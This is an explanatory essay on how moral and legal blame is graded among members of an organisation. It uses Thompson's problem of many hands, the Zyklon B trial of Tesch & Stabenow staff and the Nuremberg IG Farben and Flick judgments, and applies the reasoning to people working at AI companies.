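# Grading individual blame inside an organisation by rank, knowledge, influence and ability to refuse

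## What it means to grade blame among people in one organisation

When an organisation does harm, its members have usually taken part in different ways. One person proposed the plan, another approved it, several carried it out, and someone may have noticed the problem and kept quiet. Grading blame among them means judging how much each deserves for their own part. Philosophers call that amount a person's blameworthiness. It plausibly depends on the person's seniority, what they knew, what they could decide and what would have happened to them if they had refused.

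Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are a natural case for grading blame, because many people contribute to one system and few of them decide what happens to it. The question of blame arises only where the work does wrongful harm, so one can ask how blame would fall among AI staff without assuming that the many who believe their work does good are wrong.

### Moral blame, legal guilt and the duty to repair

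When people blame a hurricane, they mean only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers almost always set this causal sense of blame aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, a person is morally to blame only if they are both answerable for the act and at fault in it. A forklift driver whose brakes fail without warning should explain to the injured colleague what happened, but has done nothing wrong and so is not morally to blame.

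Legal guilt is a court's finding that a person's conduct met the definition of an offence, and it does not always match moral blame. Under Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one, so a manager can be badly careless and deserve blame without breaking any criminal law. Conversely, the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures, allows them to create offences of absolute liability, for which a person can be liable without any fault.

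The duty to repair harm is also distinct from blame, and can be assigned before blame is settled. In April 2010 a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. Four years later, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that investigators and courts had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill. Thompson (2004) also holds, in *The Problem of Many Hands*, that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

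The German philosopher Karl Jaspers distinguished four kinds of guilt in lectures at Heidelberg in the winter of 1945–46, as Saldukaitytė (2022) describes in *On Metaphysical Guilt and Infinite Responsibility*. Criminal guilt comes from an individual's crimes, which objective facts can prove. Every citizen bears political guilt for what their state does. Moral guilt attaches to a person's own deeds, including obedience to orders, and only that person's conscience can judge it. Metaphysical guilt comes from the solidarity of human beings with one another and can't be measured by adding up acts or efforts. A person bears it if they stood by at a murder without risking their life to stop it.

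Jaspers's view of moral guilt gives outsiders no standing to grade other people's blame. But one can accept his caution about judging another person's conscience and still ask, as Thompson does, which facts make one colleague's conduct worse than another's. Jaspers also attributed moral guilt sparingly. In Commentary's *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, he told his interviewer, Augstein, that everyone in Nazi Germany was in a position to know that the state was criminal. Yet he spoke only of political liability for most people who never made this clear to themselves. That leniency is more appropriate for a private citizen than for someone whose job is to find out such things.

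### Principals and accomplices

Criminal lawyers sort the people behind one offence into the principal, who commits it, and the accomplice, who helps or encourages. (The word has another sense in writing on AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses "principal" as agency law does, for the person on whose behalf an agent acts.)

Legal systems differ on whether helping with an offence is a lesser wrong than committing it. Under the German code, someone who intentionally induces another to commit an offence faces the same penalty as the offender, but a court must mitigate the penalty of someone who intentionally assists. By contrast, the United States Code's *Principals* (2011) makes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence "punishable as a principal". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Particular Allegations—Aiding and Abetting* describes that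 statute as abolishing the former distinction between principals and accessories. A judge may still give the helper a shorter sentence, but the statute doesn't require it.

These categories do not depend on rank. In Germany, a finance director who persuades a clerk to commit fraud gets no reduction in penalty for not handling the invoices herself, while a clerk who only assists in someone else's fraud gets a reduced penalty. The German code also requires each party to be punished according to their own guilt, regardless of anyone else's, so the clerk cannot plead that the director was more guilty.

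Whether someone who helps is an accomplice also depends on their state of mind. Under a New Hampshire statute, an accomplice must solicit or aid the offence with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it, so a clerk who suspects what the invoices are for, and wishes they were for something else, may not qualify. The statute requires less for results. If the offence is causing a death, an accomplice in the conduct that caused it needs only the state of mind about the death that the offence itself requires.

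### The mental-state ladder

The Model Penal Code defines four states of mind. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page from an open law casebook, ranks them from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a company sells software that shows nurses what dose of a drug to give, and a wrong figure in it injures patients.

An engineer who enters the wrong figure so that a hospital's patients will suffer acts purposely, because the harm is his conscious object. A product manager who finds the wrong figure but ships the update anyway to meet a deadline acts knowingly if she is aware that injuries are practically certain, even if she wishes there were none. A test lead who has seen the software occasionally double a dose, but waives the repeat test because the customer is waiting, acts recklessly. He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable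 risk, in a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his position. A reviewer who signs the release form without opening the test results is negligent. She doesn't perceive the risk but should, and her failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

Under the code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. A director who has heard from three people that the dose is probably wrong, and who avoids the file for that reason, therefore counts as knowing. The code also limits recklessness to "unjustifiable" risks, which is why surgeons can take substantial risks every day without being reckless. Staff who think that their product will save lives are in effect claiming that its risks are justified in the same way. If they are mistaken, much of the argument about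 their blame will concern how carefully they formed that belief.

The ladder leaves out power. A junior colleague who knew about the fault stands higher on it than the negligent reviewer, but might have had no way to stop the update. The reviewer could have stopped it by withholding a signature.

### Four ways in which colleagues differ

Rank is a person's place in the hierarchy. Knowledge covers what they knew and what they ought to have found out. Influence is how much their choices could have changed the outcome, whatever their title. Ability to refuse depends on what they would have lost by saying no. For example, an AI company might release a model that criminals then use to break into hospital computer systems. The example assumes that releasing the model in that state was wrong.

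| | Rank | Knowledge | Influence on the release | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Lowest, on a three-month contract | Cleaned some training data and saw no test results | None | Could leave, at the price of a reference and perhaps a visa |
| Research engineer | Middle | Watched the model break into practice systems during training | Can raise an alarm but has no vote | Has savings and offers from other firms |
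| Evaluation lead | Senior | Wrote the test report and knows which tests the team skipped | Advises, and can withhold a signature | Might lose the post |
| Chief executive | Highest | Read a one-page summary | Decides | Has no boss to fear, but has investors and competitors |

Grading blame is hard because rank, knowledge, influence and ability to refuse do not always rise together. Here the engineer knows more about the danger than the chief executive does, and probably more than the director she reports to, who sees her work summarised on a slide once a fortnight. A senior scientist whose name draws recruits to the company may have no say over a release, while a release manager two levels below him can delay it for a week. Ability to refuse does not track seniority either, since the engineer would lose less by quitting than the intern below her or the evaluation lead above her.

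### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. In his view the difficulty exists even in principle, so better records would not remove it.

Thompson rejected both of the usual approaches, hierarchical and collective. The hierarchical approach assigns responsibility to whoever is at the top. Leaders often volunteer for this, and Thompson's later work explains why they risk little by doing so. A political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for other responsible people often stops there. The collective approach holds the group responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*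 (2005) defines this as responsibility that does not attach blameworthiness to discrete individuals. Thompson does not object to fining or condemning an organisation, but he objects to blaming *only* the organisation, since its members are then either all equally blameworthy or all excused, however different their parts were.

He replaces them with personal responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) treats causation only as a threshold. The degree of responsibility depends on ignorance and compulsion, which affect how far the person could have done otherwise.

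On this account, blame increases directly with knowledge and the ability to refuse. Influence is harder to account for. If causation is only a threshold for blame, someone who contributed twice as much is not for that reason more to blame, yet it seems obvious that the chief executive who ordered the release deserves more blame than the intern who formatted the slides. Thompson can probably explain most of that intuition by the alternatives each had, because the chief executive, unlike the intern, could have delayed the release. Rank is not one of his criteria, but it matters because of what comes with it, above all duties. In his oil-rig example, an executive's failures may have contributed less to the disaster than the actions of managers and workers on the rig, but an inquiry may still rightly cite those failures among the disaster's most important causes if they were a dereliction of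 duty.

Thompson is strict about excuses. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish fast. He need not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. Someone who says "I had no choice" usually did have a choice, but only among options set by others or by circumstances. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, is still choosing, and a fair judgement has to specify which alternatives were realistically available to the person being judged.

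The excuse that best fits large organisations is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". It is often true there, since employees are replaceable. But if it clears one employee, it also clears every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, once any other act sufficient to produce that outcome is set aside.

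He also recommends describing the wrong narrowly. No single person caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but identifiable people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. The description can also cover how an organisation is run. Thompson concedes that those who knew about a structural defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and that those with the power may not have known, "though usually they should have known". A chief executive who never hears of the engineer's finding may therefore be to blame for running a company in which such findings are not passed on.

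*Excuses, excuses (2025)* applies this analysis to AI development. Drawing on earlier studies that asked developers about their moral agency, it concludes that they see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but that they lack a robust community to scrutinise their choices and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their principles. This evidence concerns developers' sense of responsibility, which is a poor guide to how much responsibility they actually bear.

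### What scales blame, and whether it divides

Thompson's criteria leave two large questions open. One is how to scale blame, which requires deciding how much weight rank, knowledge, influence and the ability to refuse each deserve, and what to conclude when they conflict. For example, an engineer may have known of a problem but been unable to stop the release, while the chief executive could have stopped it but did not know.

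The other is whether blame divides among the people who share in a wrong. Compensation does, since a thousand people splitting a bill each pay less than ten would. Some hold that each person's blame shrinks in the same way as contributors multiply, a claim called dilution, and others that each contributor can bear the full blame. The German rule that each party answers for their own guilt fits the second view better. Thompson's position does not fit either view neatly. He argues that even after we blame everyone as far as is fair, the enormity of an oil spill or a financial crisis exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. If he is right, blame is not a fixed quantity equal to the harm and divided among the contributors.

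Progress on either question needs cases in which somebody judged people of different rank for the same wrong and gave reasons. When a company pays a fine, nobody has to compare the blame of its members, but the judges in wartime trials did have to. Some tried an owner, a manager and a technician from one firm, and others had to decide when commanders answer for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish (command responsibility). The crimes included mass murder, and drawing on the judgments does not imply that work on AI resembles them. The reasoning about rank, knowledge and power may still apply. However, a criminal court answers a narrower question than a moral critic does, so a person acquitted for lack of proof may still deserve a good deal of blame.

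## The Zyklon B trial of 1946: an owner, his deputy and a technician

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the pest-control company Tesch & Stabenow: Bruno Tesch, the owner; Karl Weinbacher, his deputy; and Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician. The firm sold Zyklon B, a hydrogen cyanide pesticide, and its customers included the SS, which ran the concentration camps. The prosecution charged all three with supplying the gas "well knowing" that it would kill interned Allied nationals. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn.

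Most Zyklon B was used to kill vermin. Evonik's *Degussa in the National Socialist Era*, a company summary of an independent study by the historian Peter Hayes, estimates that the SS used 1 percent of the output to murder about a million people. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if the seller knew something about the other use. The court convicted Tesch anyway. The charge required that he knew about the killing, but not that he wanted it, and one of his stenographers testified that he had seemed as shocked by it as she was. The New Hampshire statute on accomplices, by contrast, requires purpose.

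### What the court had to be sure of

The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) reports the summing-up by the Judge Advocate, C. L. Stirling, the lawyer who advised the court. He told the three officers on the bench that they must be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch & Stabenow had supplied that gas, and that the accused knew what it was for.

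He added a test for Drosihn, the technician. He stressed Drosihn's subordinate position and asked whether any evidence showed that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If Drosihn could do neither, knowing how the SS was using the gas could not make him guilty.

Drosihn was a zoologist on a fairly small salary who spent about half the year travelling, fumigating ships and checking delousing chambers. Tesch and Weinbacher testified that he had no part in running the business. According to his lawyer, when both men were away the power of attorney passed to the chief bookkeeper, Alfred Zaun, rather than to Drosihn. But Drosihn had seen more of the camps than most people in the office, having visited Sachsenhausen, Ravensbrück and Neuengamme. He claimed to have told Tesch that he had seen things there contrary to human dignity, but he denied knowing about the gassing.

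Because of that denial, we can't be certain that Drosihn was acquitted because he was powerless. As KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme's *The Curiohaus Trials in Hamburg* explains, the officers who judged these cases had no training as judges and did not have to give reasons, and the Judge Advocate had no vote. The memorial attributes the acquittal to Drosihn's lack of influence on the business. That is probably right, given the summing-up, but the rule then comes from a few sentences by the Judge Advocate, who had also said that the court needed no direction on the law.

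The charge covered only the supply of gas, so the court judged Drosihn's influence by his power over sales. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow* (2017), an exhibition panel on the trial, states that Drosihn himself taught courses for the SS and the armed forces, which he had denied in court. If he did, he had complete control over that contribution, since he could have declined to teach. A person's influence varies from one act to another, and a moral critic can consider all of them. Drosihn later returned to the firm as a partner.

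### The evidence on knowledge

The main witness against Tesch was Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper. He testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had come across one of the reports on business trips that Tesch dictated to his secretaries. It described a meeting at which leading members of the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces, told Tesch that burying the growing numbers of Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed using prussic acid instead. According to the report, Tesch suggested releasing it in an enclosed space, as one does with vermin, and undertook to train SS men in the method. Sehm made a note of this and took it with him, but burnt it the next day on an old friend's advice.

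Two stenographers partly supported Sehm's account. Erna Biagini remembered a travel report saying that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin, but nothing in it about a conference with the army's high command. Anna Uenzelmann said that Tesch had told her about the gassing in about June 1942, after a trip to Berlin. Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that such a careful man would never have left a state secret in a file that anyone in the office could read. This argument has some force against Sehm's detailed version, but it does less to explain why the two stenographers also remembered hearing or reading that the gas could kill people.

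The Judge Advocate told the court that no conversation or document directly showed that Weinbacher knew. The case against him rested on his job. In a sworn statement reproduced in The National Archives' *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher's hands and that Weinbacher managed the firm while Tesch was away, about 200 days a year. The prosecutor argued that a man in that position had to read the travel reports to do his work, so he must have known whatever Tesch knew. Weinbacher replied that he read only some of them because there were too many.

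The prosecution also relied on the size of the deliveries. Zaun's summary of sales lists 7,479 kilograms of Zyklon B for Auschwitz in 1942 and 12,175 in 1943, compared with 180 and 427 for Neuengamme. Tesch swore that he knew nothing of these deliveries. The prosecution asked why two competent businessmen would be so sensitive about them unless they knew that so much gas could not be for delousing. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the murders would hardly have affected the figures. Hayes's 1 percent gives this argument some support, although the share at Auschwitz was presumably well above the average for all output. The volume is weak evidence by itself, but without it there is little against Weinbacher except his position.

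Such an inference is a frightening basis for a death sentence. It is easier to defend as a moral judgement, since a deputy who ran the firm for more than half the year either knew or had not read what his job required him to read. But failing to read it would be at most recklessness or negligence rather than knowledge, and that difference should affect how much blame he deserves.

Weinbacher's lawyer also argued that his client was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, and that nobody was prosecuting them despite what they claimed to have known. On the prosecution's own evidence, Sehm, the bookkeeper, had read the most explicit document in the case, while nobody had shown that Weinbacher, the deputy, ever saw it. One answer, under the Judge Advocate's test for Drosihn, is that Sehm and Biagini had no say over where the gas went, though they may have known more than Weinbacher.

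After the verdict, both lawyers asked for mercy. Tesch's lawyer said that the SS had put him under enormous pressure and would have achieved its aims without him, and that he was an unimportant accessory. Weinbacher's lawyer said that an employee might have thought the final use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility, and that the SS would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo if he had refused. The court sentenced both men to death, with no reduction for Weinbacher as second in command, and the British hanged them at Hameln on 16 May 1946.

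### The board of the supplier

Tesch & Stabenow sold the gas but did not make it. It held the sales rights east of the Elbe from Degesch, a pest-control company in Frankfurt, which got the gas from two manufacturers. The chemical group IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, and five members of Farben's managing board sat on Degesch's board of eleven. The Americans put Farben's leaders on trial at Nuremberg on charges that went far beyond poison gas. Three of those five board members were among the defendants: Wilhelm Mann, who chaired the Degesch board, Heinrich Hoerlein and Carl Wurster.

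The Nuernberg Military Tribunal cleared all three of supplying the gas. It found that they had neither "persuasive influence" on Degesch's management policies nor significant knowledge of how customers used its products. The board met infrequently, and its members received reports that were "not very enlightening". The manager, Gerhard Peters, made most operational decisions under the general supervision of Degussa, another shareholder. The judges also refused to infer guilty knowledge from large shipments to concentration camps, because everyone knew that crowded camps needed insecticide.

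Mann, the chairman of Degesch, formally outranked Weinbacher, the deputy at a firm that sold its product. The two courts nevertheless reached opposite results, and the best explanation is the difference in the men's daily work. Weinbacher handled the orders, while Mann chaired a board whose main function, in the Nuremberg tribunal's view, was to recognise the shareholders' investments. But the courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence, and Weinbacher might have fared better at Nuremberg.

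The finding on the board is harder to accept as a moral judgement. Directors who seldom meet and accept uninformative reports will have little knowledge and little influence, and both will count in their favour. Under Thompson's standard for executives, ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known, so we would also have to ask whether the directors had any reason to request better reports. Perhaps they had none, since a pesticide company selling pesticide during a war gives its board no obvious cause for alarm, and the SS was keeping the murders secret. Ignorance would be a weaker excuse for directors who knew that their product was dangerous in the wrong hands and still did not ask who was buying it.

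### The trials of Gerhard Peters

Peters knew about the extermination programme, but the tribunal could not find that his board did. In the summer of 1943 an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, swore him to secrecy on pain of death and told him about it. They then discussed at length how well different methods of killing worked, including Zyklon B. Peters went on supplying Auschwitz, and his testimony that he had kept the secret helped to clear the directors.

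German courts tried Peters repeatedly, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Faces Trial for Supplying Gas to Nazi Extermination Camp*. In 1949 a Frankfurt court sentenced him to five years for contributing to manslaughter. A higher court ruled that the crime was murder, so in 1950 the Frankfurt court convicted him of the graver offence, but again sentenced him to five years. The German Supreme Court found this too lenient, but a Wiesbaden court then reduced the sentence to four and a half years. After another successful appeal, the Wiesbaden court raised it to six. That verdict was supposed to be final, but Peters obtained a new trial on the ground that Gerstein had been troubled by his conscience.

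In May 1955 the judge acquitted Peters, accepting that Gerstein might have had scruples and diverted the gas. According to JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955), the judge found no conclusive proof that the SS had used Degesch's shipments in the gas chambers, even though Gerstein's confession had not claimed that he diverted any of the regular shipments. Otto Wolken, a former prisoner, testified that the camp stored Degesch's cans in a special basement and took them to the gas chambers in ambulances with Red Cross markings. The judge added that he could once have convicted Peters of helping with an attempted murder, but that a 1953 change to the penal code had ended punishment for participation in unsuccessful killings.

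The acquittal therefore depended on the lack of proof that Peters's gas had killed anyone, which corresponds to the second of the three facts in Hamburg, and not on his knowledge or influence. He admitted that he knew, and as manager he could at least have tried to stop the shipments. The lack of proof is a poor reason for thinking better of him. If Gerstein really had buried every can, Peters would have been lucky, but he would still have sent poison to a place where he believed it would kill people.

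The prosecution's choice of dates is more useful for grading blame. JTA's *German Juror Faints When Mass Poisoning of Jews Is Described* reports that the charge covered only the 300,000 or more people whom the SS had killed with gas that Peters supplied after his talk with Gerstein. Peters had the same job, power and product in the spring of 1943 as in the autumn, but in the prosecution's view he became an accessory when he learned what the gas was being used for and kept supplying it.

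### Does powerlessness excuse an employee who knows?

Together, the cases suggest that members of an organisation are guilty of its crime only if they knew of it and had some influence over it. The rule is sensible for a criminal court, because without the influence requirement the British could have hanged Biagini for what she read while filing. For moral blame, though, it seems to excuse too much, since an employee who cannot stop a shipment can usually resign, object or warn somebody.

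Part of the difficulty is that "no influence" covers two different situations. If Drosihn's account in court was true, he did nothing to help supply the gas, and blaming him for it would mean blaming him for what his colleagues did. A bookkeeper who invoices the gas does contribute, even though any other bookkeeper could take over the invoices. The bookkeeper cannot change the outcome but can refuse to take part in it. If they know what the gas is for and continue, they are to blame for continuing, whether or not resigning would have saved anyone. Thompson's objection to the excuse that someone else would have done it applies here too.

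Silence is harder to judge. Speaking up makes sense only if there is somebody to tell, and in Germany in 1942 a bookkeeper could hardly have gone to the police. Sehm told a friend, who advised him to burn his note, and few people would condemn either of them. (How far danger reduces blame is a separate question, raised more sharply by the trial of a soldier who shot prisoners under threat of death.) An employee in a country with a free press and courts has far more options. So the Hamburg test is too generous if influence means only authority over the decision. Drosihn had no authority, but his employer would listen to him, and by his own account he made use of that at least once.

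Gerstein's case complicates the advice to resign. He joined the SS in 1941 to work against the regime from the inside, and he took part in some of its crimes because he believed he could do most for the resistance by staying (Hébert, 1999, *Kurt Gerstein's Actions and Intentions in Light of Three Post-War Legal Proceedings*). Years earlier, when he was thinking of joining the Nazi Party, a pastor named Kurt Rehling had warned him against the same reasoning, telling him that whoever enters the avalanche "only increases the plunging mass". Hayes uses the remark as an epigraph in *From Cooperation to Complicity*.

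Whether or not Rehling is right, a person who stays to have influence gives up part of the Hamburg excuse. An engineer at an AI company who believes a planned release is wrong, but stays because she thinks she can do more good inside, is claiming some influence, so she can't also say that nothing she did could have made a difference. Her reason for staying may be a good one if she uses that influence. If she never raises the matter with anyone, she is more to blame than a colleague who knew as much but had no one to tell.

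## The Nuremberg industrialist trials: IG Farben, Flick and Krupp

The main charges against IG Farben's leaders were that they had plundered chemical companies in occupied countries and used slave labour, especially at the synthetic rubber plant Farben built near the Auschwitz concentration camp. Farben's seats on the board of Degesch, which supplied Zyklon B, were a small part of the case. Other American tribunals at Nuremberg tried executives of two steel groups, Flick and Krupp, on similar charges. The Farben trial is the most useful of the three for comparing ranks, because the defendants ranged from the chairman to a construction engineer and the judges explained why they convicted some and acquitted others.

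### How the tribunal reached individuals

According to the judgment in *The IG Farben Trial* (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, 1948), Farben employed 187,700 people in 1942. Its managing board met about every six weeks, and the members also led particular plants, product groups or sales departments. A separate supervisory board elected the managing board and could inspect the accounts, but did not run the business. Requests for money to build plants went to a technical committee of board members, scientists and engineers.

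The prosecution accused 24 men of committing crimes through Farben, but the company was not a defendant, so the judges had to connect each crime to particular people. They held that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant took part in the illegal act, or knew of it and authorised or approved it. Sitting on the managing board did not by itself make a man guilty, but if he had directed the crime or helped with it, he could not escape guilt by attributing the crime to the company.

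This rule made convictions difficult. The records had large gaps about where and when Farben's leaders had set policy, and it was sometimes unclear whether they had learned the facts that made it criminal. The judges held that the prosecution had to prove its case even where documents had been destroyed.

The IG Farben tribunal convicted 13 defendants and acquitted ten, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case*. Another defendant was too ill for trial. Sentences ranged from one and a half to eight years, including time already served. The official introduction to the case, on Legal Tools, lists nine convictions for plunder and five for slave labour, with only Fritz ter Meer convicted of both. Nobody was convicted of planning or waging aggressive war.

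| Defendant | Post | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Krauch | Chairman of the supervisory board; also a government official in charge of chemical production | Slave labour | 6 years |
| Hermann Schmitz | Chairman of the managing board | Plunder | 4 years |
| Fritz ter Meer | Managing board; chairman of the technical committee | Plunder and slave labour | 7 years |
| Georg von Schnitzler | Managing board; led the takeover of French dye makers | Plunder | 5 years |
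| Otto Ambros | Managing board; rubber expert and manager of eight plants | Slave labour | 8 years |
| Christian Schneider | Managing board; chief plant leader, coordinating housing and welfare | Nothing | Acquitted |
| Walter Dürrfeld | Chief engineer and later director at Auschwitz; not on the board | Slave labour | 8 years |
| Hans Kugler | Sales director for dyes; not on the board | Plunder | 1½ years |

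The prison sentences did not follow rank. Schmitz, the chairman, received half as long a sentence as Dürrfeld, an engineer who sat on no board or committee. Ter Meer received a year less than Ambros, although he was Ambros's superior and the tribunal convicted him on an extra count. The historian Lindner notes that the longest sentences went to the managers directly involved in building the Auschwitz plant. The judges did not explain the length of each sentence, but they presumably considered enslaving people a worse crime than seizing factories.

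### Informed approval and mere attendance

After France's defeat, Farben demanded 51 percent of Francolor, a new company that would absorb the French dye makers. Von Schnitzler knew of requests to the occupation authorities to withhold raw materials to make the owners more willing to negotiate. He delivered Farben's ultimatum and signed the agreement. The tribunal convicted him for this and for acquisitions in Poland, which he had proposed six days after the German invasion.

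The case against Schmitz rested mainly on the minutes he received of the talks with the French and regular reports on their progress. He could learn of the pressure from these, and he was in a position to change Farben's course. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg held that he had knowingly authorised and approved the takeover. But it cleared him over Poland and Alsace-Lorraine. He had presided at board meetings where those acquisitions were discussed, but the minutes contained nothing incriminating, and the acquisitions they described could have been legal. Schmitz was chairman throughout, so the verdicts differed because of what the prosecution could prove he knew.

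Kugler, the sales director, worked under von Schnitzler and ter Meer, and the judges accepted that both had far more authority than he did. They still convicted him, because he had arranged for the occupation authorities to apply the pressure and knew that the French did not freely consent. His junior position probably shortened his sentence.

Heinrich Gattineau, who also ranked below the board, had attended committee meetings where others reported on negotiations with the French drug company Rhône-Poulenc. The judges held that his presence alone was not enough to convict him, and acquitted him. But his case is a weak test of whether attendance can make a person guilty, because the judges had already ruled that the Rhône-Poulenc deal was not plunder.

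### Who was guilty at Auschwitz

In 1940 the German economics ministry told Farben to choose a site in Silesia for a new rubber plant. Ambros recommended Auschwitz, which had coal, water and raw materials nearby and was safe from air attack from the west. Auschwitz also had a concentration camp. The judges found that the camp was an important factor in the choice, though perhaps not the deciding one, and that Farben planned from the beginning to use prisoners. In the first winter, many prisoners lacked the food and clothing to withstand heavy construction work, and the SS sent many of those who became too weak to the gas chambers at Birkenau.

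Dürrfeld supervised the construction, often inspected the site and dealt with the camp's commandant, Rudolf Höss, over the supply of prisoners. The tribunal named him, Ambros and the board's fuel expert, Heinrich Bütefisch, as directly responsible. It found that they had taken the initiative in obtaining the labour and shared responsibility with the SS and the building contractors for the prisoners' mistreatment. Dürrfeld's eight-year sentence makes sense if influence means control over the particular wrong. He was a technical man, like Drosihn at Tesch & Stabenow, but he ran the building site, whereas Drosihn apparently had no say over gas sales.

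Ter Meer was further from the project, and said he was not certain whether Ambros had told him about the plan to use prisoners. The judges inferred that he knew, because Ambros reported to him in detail and they thought it unreasonable to suppose that the two men discussed transport and water but not labour, one of the project's chief problems. Ter Meer had also visited the site twice. He himself said that Höss preferred to keep his prisoners working inside the camp, which suggested that Farben had asked for them.

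The judges acquitted eight other members of the technical committee of using slave labour, although the committee had voted money for the plant and for housing its workers. Ernst Struss, who directed the committee's office, testified that the members certainly knew Farben employed camp prisoners and forced labourers, and that the committee had approved credits for barracks for 160,000 foreign workers. Ambros had mentioned the prisoners in a report to the committee in April 1941, but the judges said nobody had shown how much he disclosed. They reasoned that each member was busy with his own plant and did not have to assume that a colleague was going further than the government's orders required.

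The judges also acquitted Schmitz and six other board members of using slave labour, because they thought these men must have known even less about Auschwitz than the technical committee did. This is an odd reason to acquit Schmitz, since he was the chairman.

### Necessity and the test of initiative

The US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted these board members of the slave labour charge, although it found that they all knew slave labour was used extensively. It acquitted most of them because it accepted the defence of necessity. The state set production quotas, controlled the supply of workers and threatened anyone who broke its labour rules with penalties that included concentration camps and death. The judges believed that the state would have treated a Farben executive's open refusal as sabotage, and that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of such an executive.

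The tribunals asked whether a moral choice was in fact possible, a test they took from the International Military Tribunal, which had tried the principal Nazi leaders. A defendant could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order, went beyond what it required or acted on his own initiative. Because initiative removed this excuse, it often decided whether a man was guilty, as well as making a proven offence more serious.

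The main precedent was the Flick judgment of December 1947. Friedrich Flick, the dominant figure in German steel and coal, stood trial with five business associates. The judges excused four of the associates for using forced labour, because state officials allocated the workers and no plant manager could effectively object. They did not excuse Bernhard Weiss, who had sought to build more freight cars than the government's quota required and helped secure Russian prisoners of war for the work, or Flick, who knew what Weiss was doing and approved it. Both had acted voluntarily to keep the plant busy.

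Flick was sentenced to seven years in prison, according to *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*, Mazal Library's copy of the trial record. The sentence also covered plunder and financial support for the SS, so it does not measure his blame for forced labour alone. Weiss was convicted only of forced labour. Otto Steinbrinck, one of the four men excused on that count, was still convicted for his links with the SS.

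The Flick ruling is sensible but limited. A manager who asks for more forced workers than the state demands cannot say that he took them out of fear. But a manager who asks for nothing extra may be just as willing. Suppose two plant managers are each ordered to take a hundred prisoners. One is appalled but afraid to refuse, while the other is short of staff and delighted. The threat explains only the first man's conduct, yet under the ruling both could plead necessity if they did no more than the order required.

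### Judge Hebert's dissent

Paul Hebert, one of the three Farben judges, thought the other two had excused men of the second kind. In a court statement reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, he said every member of the managing board was guilty of using slave labour, which would have added 15 convictions to the tribunal's five. He agreed with acquitting Kugler, Gattineau and Erich von der Heyde on this count because they were not on the board.

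In the full dissent he filed five months later, Hebert argued that the law governing the trial allowed government orders to reduce a punishment but not to remove guilt. Otherwise, he thought, a dictator could excuse almost everyone by making crimes compulsory, and Hitler alone would be responsible. He also denied that the Farben directors had acted out of fear. In his view, they wanted what the state ordered because they were short of workers and wanted to meet their production targets, which Farben's own planners, led by Krauch, had largely set. Hebert believed that men with such specialised knowledge could have found ways to avoid much of the forced labour without openly defying Hitler.

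His colleagues had found it unreasonable to think that Ambros had told ter Meer nothing about labour. He argued that it was just as unreasonable to think that the board, which stood above both men, had approved such a huge project without hearing where the workers would come from. The number of prisoners at the plant rose from 700 in 1941 to more than 7,000 by the end of 1943. Krauch had stated before the trial that the board members knew about the prisoners and did not protest.

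Hebert's colleagues looked for initiative in recruiting workers. His best argument against this was that such negotiations took place far below the level at which many of the defendants operated. Directors contribute by approving a policy and paying for it. If only the people who negotiate with the camp commandant can show initiative, the board will nearly always look passive, and the test will favour the people with the most power to stop the project.

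He supported this with a 1904 Colorado case in which a court upheld the conviction of an assistant superintendent at a cotton mill that employed a child under the legal age. Nobody had shown that the assistant superintendent personally hired the child, but he had authority over hiring and either knew about the child or would have known if he had been diligent.

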